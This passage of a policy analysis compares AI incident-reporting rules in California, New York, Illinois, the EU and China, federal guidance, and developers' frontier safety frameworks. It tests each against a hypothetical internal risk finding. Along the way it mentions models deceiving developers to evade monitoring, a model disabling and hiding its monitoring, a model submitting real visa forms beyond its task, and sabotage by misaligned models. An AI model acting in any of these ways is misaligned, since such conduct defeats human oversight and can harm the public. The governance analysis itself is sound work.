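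- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Only the rule on deception has a risk-based trigger. If thieves copied a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, the rule on weights would not require the developer to report the theft until somebody was hurt, which could be months later.

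The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that also deals with earthquakes and wildfires. If an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The shorter deadline applies only once something qualifies as a critical safety incident, so it doesn't cover a finding.

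Whether the company must report the invented finding depends largely on what the model did in the tests. If the testers based their estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe on the model's skill at hacking, there would be no incident to report. If the model had disabled its own monitoring and hidden the fact during an ordinary coding exercise, the rule on deception might apply, since nobody designed the exercise to provoke deception. The company would still have to decide whether the episode demonstrated a "materially increased" risk, and its lawyers and safety team could reasonably disagree.

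The summaries come closest to a duty to report a finding. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its models. Nobody has to be hurt first, and the statute sets no minimum probability. A catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material" by definition, and a company might argue that 1 in 1,000 is too small to be material. But the duty covers assessments, so the safer reading is that the company must send a summary even if it concluded that the risk was low.

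The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and gives the office in writing. If the testers reached their estimate the day after the company sent a summary, the state might not learn of it for three months. By the testers' figures, the chance of a catastrophe during that wait is about 1 in 4,000. The statute provides for written updates "as appropriate", so the company decides whether the finding can wait. It also has no rule for summarizing a disagreement among the company's testers.

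A large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results before or when it releases a model. It may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain the removal as far as those concerns allow and keep the full version for five years. The developer doesn't have to publish a finding made after the release unless it substantially modifies the model. If employees also use the model internally, the finding would have to go into the next confidential summary.

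Few people in the state government will read that summary. The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the public can't obtain summaries or incident reports under the state's public records law. The office and the attorney general may forward incident reports, and reports from protected employees, to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. This provision doesn't cover summaries, so the documents that come closest to containing a finding have no formal route to the governor. The statute doesn't expressly forbid the office from telling the governor about a summary, however, and since the office is part of the governor's administration, its director could raise the matter in person.

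The yearly report doesn't fill this gap. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and the legislature anonymized, combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report does not have to mention risk assessments, even if every large developer in California filed an alarming one that year.

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report an incident, fails to send a required summary or breaks its own frontier safety framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a company just above the revenue cut-off, each penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but this penalty does not apply to them. The attorney general can also act against a large developer that makes a materially false or misleading statement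 about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company would be taking a legal risk if it told the state that its internal models posed no serious danger while its testers stood by the 1 in 1,000 estimate.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York copied California's definitions but shortened the deadline. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same four kinds of event as critical safety incidents. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that the state's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the financial regulator, opened a registration portal for large developers on November 10, 2026. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced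 a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has happened, or of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that it has. The second condition stops a company from delaying the deadline by keeping its investigation open. As in California, the developer must disclose within 24 hours any incident that puts people in imminent danger. These deadlines don't make a developer report a finding any sooner, because the list of incidents is the same as California's.

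New York handles the summaries of internal risk somewhat better. The current rules, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), set the same three-month schedule, but the state must agree to any alternative a developer proposes. DIGIT may pass the summaries and incident reports to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. From 2028, its yearly report goes to the governor and legislative leaders and may include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. DIGIT could therefore tell the governor, in general terms, that several companies had found a similar danger. But the report could arrive a year after the first of those findings, and the office could leave the subject out.

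Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, and the act gives private individuals no right to sue over violations. This protection is meant to encourage honest reports, but the attorney general can still read them. Hoefer notes that a candid account of what failed, and when the engineers knew, is as useful to a prosecutor or a plaintiff as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to send the shortest summary the law allows.

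Illinois became the third state with such a law on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general within 72 hours. They must also send the agency regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use.

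Illinois also requires independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, says the emergency management agency will receive the audit reports. If an auditor thought the developer had played down the 1 in 1,000 estimate, the agency might learn of it from the auditor. The first yearly report on incidents isn't due until January 1, 2029.

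By early 2027, California, New York and Illinois could each hold the same finding in confidential files. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states exchange the reports securely through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would help state officials compare what they know, but it would not bring the finding to the president, who leads the only government in the country with intelligence agencies and the power to negotiate with foreign leaders.

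Congress had not created a federal equivalent by the end of November 2026. Representative Deborah Ross's 2024 bill on AI incidents would have had NIST add AI weaknesses to a national database, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. Government testers could then produce a finding without waiting for a company to report one. This bill will also lapse unless Congress passes it before its term ends in early January 2027.

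### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, and sometimes to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, directly or indirectly: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in August 2026, and it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, this is far more than California's $1 million penalty.

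The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. A signatory has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The 5-day category includes the theft of a model's weights, even if no one has been hurt. EU regulators could therefore receive a report within a week of a theft that a developer would have to report to California only if it led to an injury.

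The Code also comes close to requiring developers to report a finding. Before a signatory puts a model on the European market, it must give the AI Office a report that describes the model's systemic risks (broadly, risks of large-scale harm) and explains why the company considers them acceptable. If the company later has reason to think this explanation no longer holds, it must update the report. A developer with the invented finding would probably have to update its report if the model were already on the European market. If only the company's own employees were using the model, the duty might not apply, because the act mainly concerns models on the market.

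The AI Act provides another risk-based route, in which a panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at the European level. But the panel would first have to learn of the finding, and the testers' estimate would normally stay inside the company. Neither the act nor the Code requires the AI Office to tell a president or prime minister about an incident report, a risk report or an alert from the panel.

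China has much shorter deadlines, but they cover cybersecurity incidents rather than dangerous AI generally. Under rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report larger incidents within 1 hour, and most other network operators have 4 hours to tell the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration. Officials must then pass the most serious cases to the national level within an hour. None of the American or European laws moves reports up the hierarchy as quickly, although the Chinese rules name agencies as the recipients, not the premier.

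The invented finding would not start that process, because no network has failed and nobody has lost any data. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require companies to deal with illegal content and report it to the authorities, and some companies must pass a security assessment. But the measures apply to public services and exclude models that a company only develops and uses internally. They would not oblige a Chinese developer to tell officials about the finding, though it might well do so anyway, given how closely the state supervises the industry.

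### The federal guidance of October 2026

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is the voluntary guidance that followed the Super Intelligence Force's demand. It covers incidents that occur while a company trains or tests AI agents, and its ten practices range from limiting what an agent can reach to restoring safe operation. The last three, on reporting, are to coordinate with those affected, notify the government and inform the public. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026), a trade-press account, describes it as the government's most detailed guidance on securing the closed environments in which companies test models.

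The guidance covers events that the state laws miss. Hoefer describes one of Anthropic's models that was supposed to practice on a copy of a government form. It found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August 2026. Nobody was hurt, so under SB 53 the episode would count only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that demonstrated a much greater danger. Under the federal definition it looks like a control incident, because the model took significant actions outside its task that nobody had told it to take.

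The definition covers only "uninstructed" actions, so a model that obeys a criminal's hidden instructions has not caused a control incident. If the invented finding were that a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen, the guidance would not cover the danger even after someone had used the model that way. The testers' estimate alone would not count as a near miss either, although the company could report it along with a test run in which the model almost got past its restrictions.

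Under the guidance, developers set their own criteria for incidents and near misses, and the agencies have left a common severity score for future work. Two companies could therefore treat the same test result differently. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports that the agency planned more work on sharing incident information after a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants.

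The guidance could become binding indirectly. California and New York allow their agencies to accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's own incident-reporting rules if its reporting standards are equivalent or stricter. A developer that chose this option would break state law if it then failed to follow the federal document. New York would require the developer to send copies of its federal reports to DIGIT, but the California statute has no such requirement, so officials there might receive fewer reports than before. The October guidance would first have to qualify as equivalent or stricter, and it might not because it excludes deliberate misuse.

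None of the reporting rules in the table requires a developer to tell a head of government. The only leader who learns of an event under any of them is a state governor, usually long after it happens.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Is a head of government informed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, incidents | Harm, or a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; police or another authority in urgent cases | The governor may receive individual reports and gets a yearly summary |
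| California SB 53, risk summaries | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or a schedule the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services | No formal route |
| New York RAISE, incidents | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | DIGIT; police or another authority in urgent cases | The governor gets a yearly report from 2028 |
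| New York RAISE, risk summaries | Same as California | Every three months, or a schedule DIGIT accepts | DIGIT | Possibly, if DIGIT includes them in the yearly report |
| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incidents; assessments of internal risk | 72 hours for incidents; regular summaries | Emergency management agency; also the attorney general for incidents | No direct notice; first yearly report in 2029 |
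| EU AI Act and Code | Serious incidents | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | No formal route |
| China's cybersecurity rules | Larger cybersecurity incidents | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | Sector regulators and police, or the provincial cyberspace office | The premier is not a named recipient |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | Control incidents and near misses | Voluntary | NIST, the NSA and CISA | No formal route |

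### A test on ten incidents

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examines whether rules of this kind would catch the events they are meant to catch. It sets out eight criteria of its own, framed as a series of questions, for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. The first is whether AI helped to cause the event. Later ones include how severe the harm was, whether it crossed borders, whether anyone could reverse it and whether a near miss had revealed a weakness that other systems share.

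Three kinds of event go straight to the highest level, even if nobody has been harmed: a model helping someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer losing control of a model. Gomez and colleagues borrowed the idea from the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report a single case of smallpox without waiting to see whether it spreads.

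The team then worked through ten documented incidents, asking at each step what evidence was available at the time and how different details would change the answer. Five of the ten met their criteria for escalation, including a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool. Two more met the criteria for a lower-level alert, and the team discarded the other three.

Gomez and colleagues compared these results with the laws and concluded that the EU AI Act and SB 53 mostly wait for confirmed harm, even where waiting defeats the purpose. A developer may see that a user has obtained help with a weapon, but it cannot see what the user does next. The police might later find the victims without knowing that a model was involved. Gomez and colleagues would require early reports where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and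 no single party can see both the danger and its consequences. The rule on deception was the only trigger they found in SB 53 that doesn't require harm.

This evidence is limited because the team tested their own criteria on a small sample, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently. Their verdict on the laws comes mainly from reading the triggers, not from a case in which a trigger caused a report to arrive too late. For stolen weights, the argument is convincing without such a case, because the theft is the last point at which the developer can be sure of having something to report. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report, similarly advises governments to consider mandatory reporting of AI risks and potential incidents. It warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant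 resources before anyone detects the danger.

The discarded incidents show a weakness in the team's criteria. The team dropped an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. In another case, OpenAI allegedly didn't alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The team excluded it because AI had not caused the attack. Yet the ricin case involved weak evidence of a serious danger, and in the OpenAI case a warning never reached the people who could act on it. These are the two main difficulties with a low-probability finding.

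The invented finding would not meet Gomez and colleagues' criteria either. They accept that a company's internal tests may reveal dangers before release, but their criteria apply when someone observes the danger in real use.

They also criticize SB 53 for measuring catastrophe by the damage from a single incident, with no rule for adding smaller incidents together. This criticism applies to findings as much as to incidents. EU rules, by contrast, require banks and other financial firms to combine computer failures with the same cause. An AI agency with a similar rule could notice that five companies had each reported a small risk from the same training method, even if no single report looked urgent.

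### Reporting whatever weakens the safety argument

Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, proposes a different trigger for reporting. Before releasing a frontier model, its developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't threaten national security. The main conclusion might be that the model creates no unacceptable risk of cyberattack. Narrower claims would support it, each backed by evidence such as an experiment in which using the model didn't make novices better at finding security flaws. After the release, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a government agency about any event that weakened one of the claims.

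In Ortega's example, a developer has claimed that its model can't meaningfully help a technical person without cyber expertise to intercept communications at critical infrastructure. It then discovers that an attacker is using the model to learn how to do this at an electricity substation. The developer must report the discovery even if the power supply hasn't been disrupted, because the claim was wrong.

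American nuclear regulation already works similarly. In 2024 a power company in Connecticut notified the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that a backup containment structure had not worked for eight hours. There was no sign of a meltdown, but the structure was part of why the plant was considered safe. Laboratories that do genetic engineering must likewise report an organism that escapes containment, even if it never came close to making anyone ill.

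Under Ortega's proposal, the company would make much of the difficult judgment before an emergency by writing a list of claims for its incident team to compare events with. He notes that the OECD's broader definition of a hazard leaves the team to decide during an emergency whether an event "could plausibly" lead to serious harm, perhaps with no specialist on duty. Apollo Research describes the aim as avoiding both missed threats and unnecessary alarms, and warns that an overly complicated definition would also slow the response during an attack.

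Ortega acknowledges that a developer could cheat by making fewer claims, since it would then have fewer events to report. He suggests that the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, so that almost any serious event would count against one of them. He doesn't say how strong the evidence must be before an event "weakens" a claim, so a company could keep running tests and claim that the 24-hour reporting period hadn't started.

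The scheme would need two changes to apply to the invented finding. First, it covers models after public release, so it would have to extend to models used only inside the company, like the one in the example. Ortega notes that developers could write cases for internal use too. Second, the agency would have to treat a new test result as an event, which seems a natural extension because test results are the main evidence for the claims.

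With those changes, whether the company had to report within 24 hours would depend on how it had worded its claims. If it had claimed that the model never tries to bypass its restrictions, and the tests showed that the model sometimes does, it would have to report within 24 hours instead of waiting up to three months for the next summary. If it had claimed only that the risk was "acceptable", it could say that 1 in 1,000 was within the range it had always accepted. To prevent that, the agency would have to make the company state a number in advance, and someone would have to choose it.

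## The view that developers should decide what to share and when

Supporters of developer discretion would let each company set its own acceptable level of risk and decide whether to warn. Under Ortega's scheme, by contrast, an agency could make a developer commit to an acceptable level in advance. The largest developers mostly accept a duty to report serious incidents, but they would rather keep control over findings and near misses. The evidence is weakest in these cases, and the developers argue that a broad legal duty to report them would make companies less open.

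### Why the developer might judge best

The people who ran the tests behind the hypothetical finding know what tools the model had, how they worded its instructions and which runs crashed. Officials who received a two-page summary would have to ask the company for almost everything they needed to check the finding. Some testers suspect that an oddity in the laboratory setup caused the result, and repeating the runs might settle that within days. If the company reported on the first day and the suspicion proved right, officials would have prepared for a danger that didn't exist, and they might take the company's next report less seriously.

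The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from an industry body of large developers, makes the general argument for this view. It distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous and often voluntary, from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after a defined event. The brief generally treats near misses, false positives and early warning signs as matters for voluntary sharing. For example, a developer might informally brief an agency on a new capability or the first results of its own adversarial testing.

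The Forum gives several reasons for keeping mandatory duties narrow. Like Wei and Heim, it warns that too many reports can overwhelm an agency, and that companies would interpret a vague definition in different ways. Companies will also share worrying results less if sharing them can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. Deadlines that don't give engineers time to find the cause can produce unreliable reports.

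The Forum offers no data for these claims, and its members are the companies that would have to report. The point about candor is still plausible, given the fear of reprisal that Wei and Heim found in other industries. The point about deadlines is weaker, because a rule can require a short first notice and a fuller account later. The EU's Code of Practice does this for serious incidents. After the first report, a company sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the problem, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

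Reporting below the mandatory threshold can be voluntary without leaving the decision to a company's leaders alone. In American aviation, the law requires operators to report accidents, while NASA runs a confidential program that collects voluntary reports of near misses. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can all submit reports, and an airline's management can't veto them.

In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information. The companies in the pilot are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can share vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and "capabilities of concern", which include dangerous skills in biology or hacking and a model's ability to act on its own. A company that receives a warning may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving its tests or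 monitoring.

The invented finding could well count as a capability of concern, so five competitors might learn of it before any government did. Telling them would be valuable because each could look for the same behavior in its own models. But the nine permitted uses do not include passing the warning to a government, and the Forum says it is still exploring sharing with governments. The Forum reports "concrete safety and security improvements" from the first year but gives no examples.

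OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in August 2026 is better evidence for discretion. OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on August 7, the day after it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had a "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. It disclosed this preliminary and uncertain finding although no incident had triggered the state reporting rules.

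On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the early result and reported that the model met the Critical threshold. If the company had waited for certainty, the public would have heard more than three weeks later than it did.

One case can't show that companies usually behave this way. OpenAI was already under scrutiny because of the Hugging Face incident, and announcing that a forthcoming model is exceptionally capable may attract customers as well as worry them. A finding that a model deceives its developer would not attract them. OpenAI said it would work with government agencies to test Astra, but it did not say it had warned any government before telling the public.

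### What the companies have promised

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, compared what leading developers had promised to tell governments about dangerous models. It found a commitment at Anthropic, a weaker one at Google DeepMind, and none at OpenAI, Meta or xAI. The Chinese developer Z.ai told the institute that it had government contacts and a 24-hour communication protocol for particular kinds of danger, which is more specific than Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's commitment.

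Anthropic promised at the time that it "will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protection than ASL-2, the second level on the company's own scale of safeguards. The wording was firm, and the promise applied before any harm occurred. But it depended on the safeguards a model needed, so it would not have covered a new danger that didn't change them. By then Anthropic was already using the next level, ASL-3, for models that might help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, so officials would have learned little from a notice that another model needed more than ASL-2.

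The promise is missing from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8. Anthropic probably removed it when it rewrote the whole policy in February, because none of the later change notes mentions the removal. The company now promises to publish a "Risk Report" every three to six months, describing its evidence, safeguards and reasons for thinking the benefits justify the risks. It also promises to publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analyzed. This second promise covers only the automation of research and sabotage by a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

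Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve each Risk Report and decide whether to continue development. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company. Governments can read the published version like anyone else. The closest remaining provision to a government notice covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons. For those models, Anthropic says it will identify the most worrying routes to an attack and share them with "policymakers", along with policy recommendations. That could help officials prepare, but it doesn't oblige the company to tell them about a particular test result.

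Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on April 17, 2026, retains the earlier wording that the company will "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities". This applies when a model has reached a "critical capability level", meaning a level of ability that could lead to severe harm without safeguards. The model must also pose an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", and sharing must help make frontier AI safer. The information may include test designs, results and plans for reducing the risk.

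The same sentence now appears to cover less. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the previous version of Google's framework, which included critical levels for misalignment. In the new version, a model skilled enough at hiding its actions that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control reaches only a lower, "tracked" level. Google's promise to share information applies only to critical levels. Its critical levels for models that greatly speed up AI research take misalignment into account, but a model could be good at evading oversight without reaching them.

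Google doesn't name the person who decides whether to tell a government. Its Frontier Safety Framework refers to an "appropriate governance function" that judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and to legal, compliance and safety reviews. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the update overall but called its governance section thin and noted how much still depended on internal judgment.

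OpenAI had no notification clause in the November comparison. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. When an incident occurs, the company checks whether the law requires a report and whether any other contact with outsiders is "advisable". If a report is mandatory, OpenAI will send it to the "appropriate authorities" by the deadline. OpenAI makes no general promise to notify a government of a finding.

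OpenAI says it will update its report on a model covered by the EU's AI Act if it has good reason to think the case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. But it will do so only after completing a new risk assessment, so the preliminary evidence would stay inside the company until then.

It is also harder to tell who at OpenAI would make the decision. Under OpenAI's voluntary safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and senior leaders decide. The company was revising that policy in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company denied this, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

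The evidence on the other American developers comes from late 2025, when METR compared twelve companies' policies and listed nine common elements, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and conditions for halting development. Notifying a government was not one of them. In the passages on thresholds that METR quotes, the companies mostly describe internal steps. Meta will stop development if it can't reduce a critical risk, Amazon's development team will add safeguards, and Microsoft will use its risk ratings to guide release decisions. xAI describes procedures that it "may utilize".

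| Company | Trigger | Recipient | Wording | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Regular schedule, or an internal model with significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research | The public | "will publish" | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google, April 2026 | A critical capability level with an unmitigated and material risk to public safety | "Appropriate government authorities" | "aim to share" | Not named |
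| OpenAI, May 2026 | An incident that the law makes reportable | "Appropriate authorities" | "will" if the law requires it; otherwise if "advisable" | Not named |
| Meta and xAI, November 2025 | None found | None found | None found | None found |

None of the promises in the table mentions a head of government. In Google's promise, "appropriate authorities" could mean the White House, but Google could keep the promise by writing to a technical agency.

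### The invented finding at Anthropic and at Google

Suppose the testers at Anthropic think the model, which employees use for ordinary work, might sabotage the company's systems. The promise to publish within 30 days would apply if the company determined that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those it had already analyzed in public. "Could pose" is a low standard of evidence, which suits a finding that the testers dispute. But the 30 days begin only when the company determines this, and it might reasonably spend several weeks repeating the tests first. By the testers' estimate, the chance of catastrophe during the 30 days alone is about 1 in 12,000.

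The comparison with earlier models is another problem. If Anthropic had already published a 1 in 1,000 risk for an older model, a new model with the same risk would not require a separate analysis. Officials who read the older report would know roughly how dangerous each model was, but they might not know that the company was now running both.

Anthropic could also remove details from the published analysis to protect trade secrets or public safety. The company promises to show the full text of its regular Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, and in some cases to outside reviewers, but it does not promise to show it to the government. A president's advisers might therefore have to ask Anthropic for information that hundreds of its staff already had.

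Google might never share the same finding outside the company. An ability to evade oversight would put the model at the tracked level, so Google's promise to tell a government would not apply unless the model had also reached a critical level. Google would assess the remaining risk from sensitive internal uses, such as building security systems, and could add monitoring, then argue that the risk was no longer "unmitigated". But if Google told the government, officials might receive the test design and results in confidence, which could be more useful to them than an edited public report.

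The result is reversed if the tests suggest that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Google has critical levels for that danger, so its promise might apply even though only employees use the model. Anthropic's promise about internal models doesn't cover biological weapons, and the company might publish nothing about the danger until it releases the model.

### How California turns a promise into a duty

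SB 53 requires every large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. METR explains that the commitments in the framework are legally binding, so breaking one exposes the developer to the law's $1 million penalty. A company that promises in its framework to report findings could therefore be legally required to report them, even where the statute itself doesn't require it.

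Suppose a developer's framework included the sentence "We will tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of any internal estimate above 1 in 10,000." To prove a violation, California's attorney general would need the dates of the estimate and the notice. If the framework used Google's wording instead, few cases would succeed, because the attorney general would have to show that the company itself had judged the risk unmitigated and material, that sharing would have improved safety, and that the company had not aimed to share.

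The California State Assembly analysis notes that the bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose about their approach to catastrophic risk. A developer takes on legal risk by making a precise promise and almost none by making a vague one, so its lawyers have an obvious reason to prefer phrases like "aim to". The legislature could remove this incentive by requiring every framework to name a recipient, a deadline and the person who decides.

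Companies can also leave a promise out of the document that California enforces. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Shortly before SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, Anthropic wrote that the law would ensure that companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". In late February the company replaced its voluntary policy, and the new version seems to have dropped the promise to notify the government. Anthropic published the new version and its reasons for the change, but SB 53 does not hold a company to a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy.

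OpenAI says it will publish any material change to its governance framework, with a justification, within 30 days. A company could therefore withdraw a promise to notify even if it was made in the enforceable document, provided it did so openly and hadn't already broken the promise.

### When the company pays for its own warning

The main objection to this view is that the company that decides whether to warn also bears much of the cost of warning. This matters even if everyone involved is honest. For example, suppose warning the government would certainly prevent a catastrophe, but would cost a company worth $100 billion about $200 million in delayed sales. The catastrophe would destroy the company and do $1 trillion of damage in all.

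At a probability of 1 in 1,000, the company's expected loss from silence is $100 million, which is less than the $200 million cost of a warning. The expected loss to everyone together is $1 billion, five times that cost. A company that considered only its own losses would therefore warn once the probability passed 1 in 500, while the public would want a warning from 1 in 5,000. These figures are invented, and executives care about more than money, but the gap exists whenever a company can lose less than the public can.

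Competition could discourage a developer from reporting a danger that all developers share, because that developer may face a delay while the others carry on. Anthropic explains that it gave up some of its earlier unconditional safety commitments for a similar reason, because a careful company that paused alone might let less careful rivals set the pace.

Developers can reply that staying silent is riskier for them than the calculation suggests. At Anthropic, some of the 200 or more employees who read a full Risk Report could object if the public version hid something important, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. A company that concealed a finding before a catastrophe would also face lawsuits and perhaps prosecution. This reply has some force when many people know about a finding, but much less when only three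 testers and a manager know, as might be the case in the first week.

Another reply is that a legal duty to report bad news can't force a company to look for it. If every alarming estimate had to go to the government, managers might tell testers not to put numbers on risks, or might not run the test at all. This is a serious problem for any rule that applies to findings, but a law could reduce it by requiring the tests as well as the reports, which is roughly what some developers now propose.

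OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) argues that "democratic governments—not private companies acting alone" should set the rules. It would require developers to have their most capable models evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US Commerce Department office, before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards, but the company would still decide whether to release the model. Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (September 2026), written on OpenAI's behalf, called for mandatory national safety requirements. Anthropic's policy likewise concludes that outside bodies should ultimately judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.

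OpenAI's plan would still leave the company considerable discretion over the hypothetical finding. The duty to report incidents would cover "deployed models", and a test result isn't an incident anyway. Independent assessors would periodically examine powerful models in internal use and send their findings to CAISI, whose director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet member. A finding could then reach someone who speaks to the president regularly. But if the testers made their estimate just after the assessors had left, the company would decide whether to tell CAISI before the next visit.

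## The view that staff and outside evaluators need their own route to government

The company might decide that the 1 in 1,000 estimate reflects an oddity in the laboratory setup and tell nobody, even though one of the testers still thinks the danger is real. Requiring the company to report may then achieve nothing, because the managers who would make the report believe there is nothing to report. Managers at a NASA contractor similarly overruled engineers who opposed launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Supporters of an insider route want the law to protect a tester who goes to the government anyway, and many of them also want outside evaluators to have this freedom.

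Even a modest willingness to speak up could reduce the number of real findings that stay inside the company. Suppose managers wrongly dismiss 30% of real findings, and each of three testers would take a dismissed finding outside the company 20% of the time if the law protected them. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, so the share of real findings that never leave the company falls from 30% to about 15%. This assumes that the testers decide independently, which is doubtful in a small team that works closely together.

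### The 2024 "right to warn" letter

The modern campaign dates from June 4, 2024, when thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter. Eleven had worked at OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues argued that companies knew far more about the dangers of their systems than they were required to tell governments, and had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Confidentiality agreements stopped employees from giving governments this information themselves. Ordinary whistleblower law offered little help because it focuses on illegal activity, and many AI risks were not yet regulated. For example, a company that keeps using a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe may be breaking no law.

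The signers asked companies for four commitments:

- Companies would not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding benefits that staff had already earned.
- Staff could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
- Companies would support open criticism, including in public, as long as it protected trade secrets.
- Companies would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

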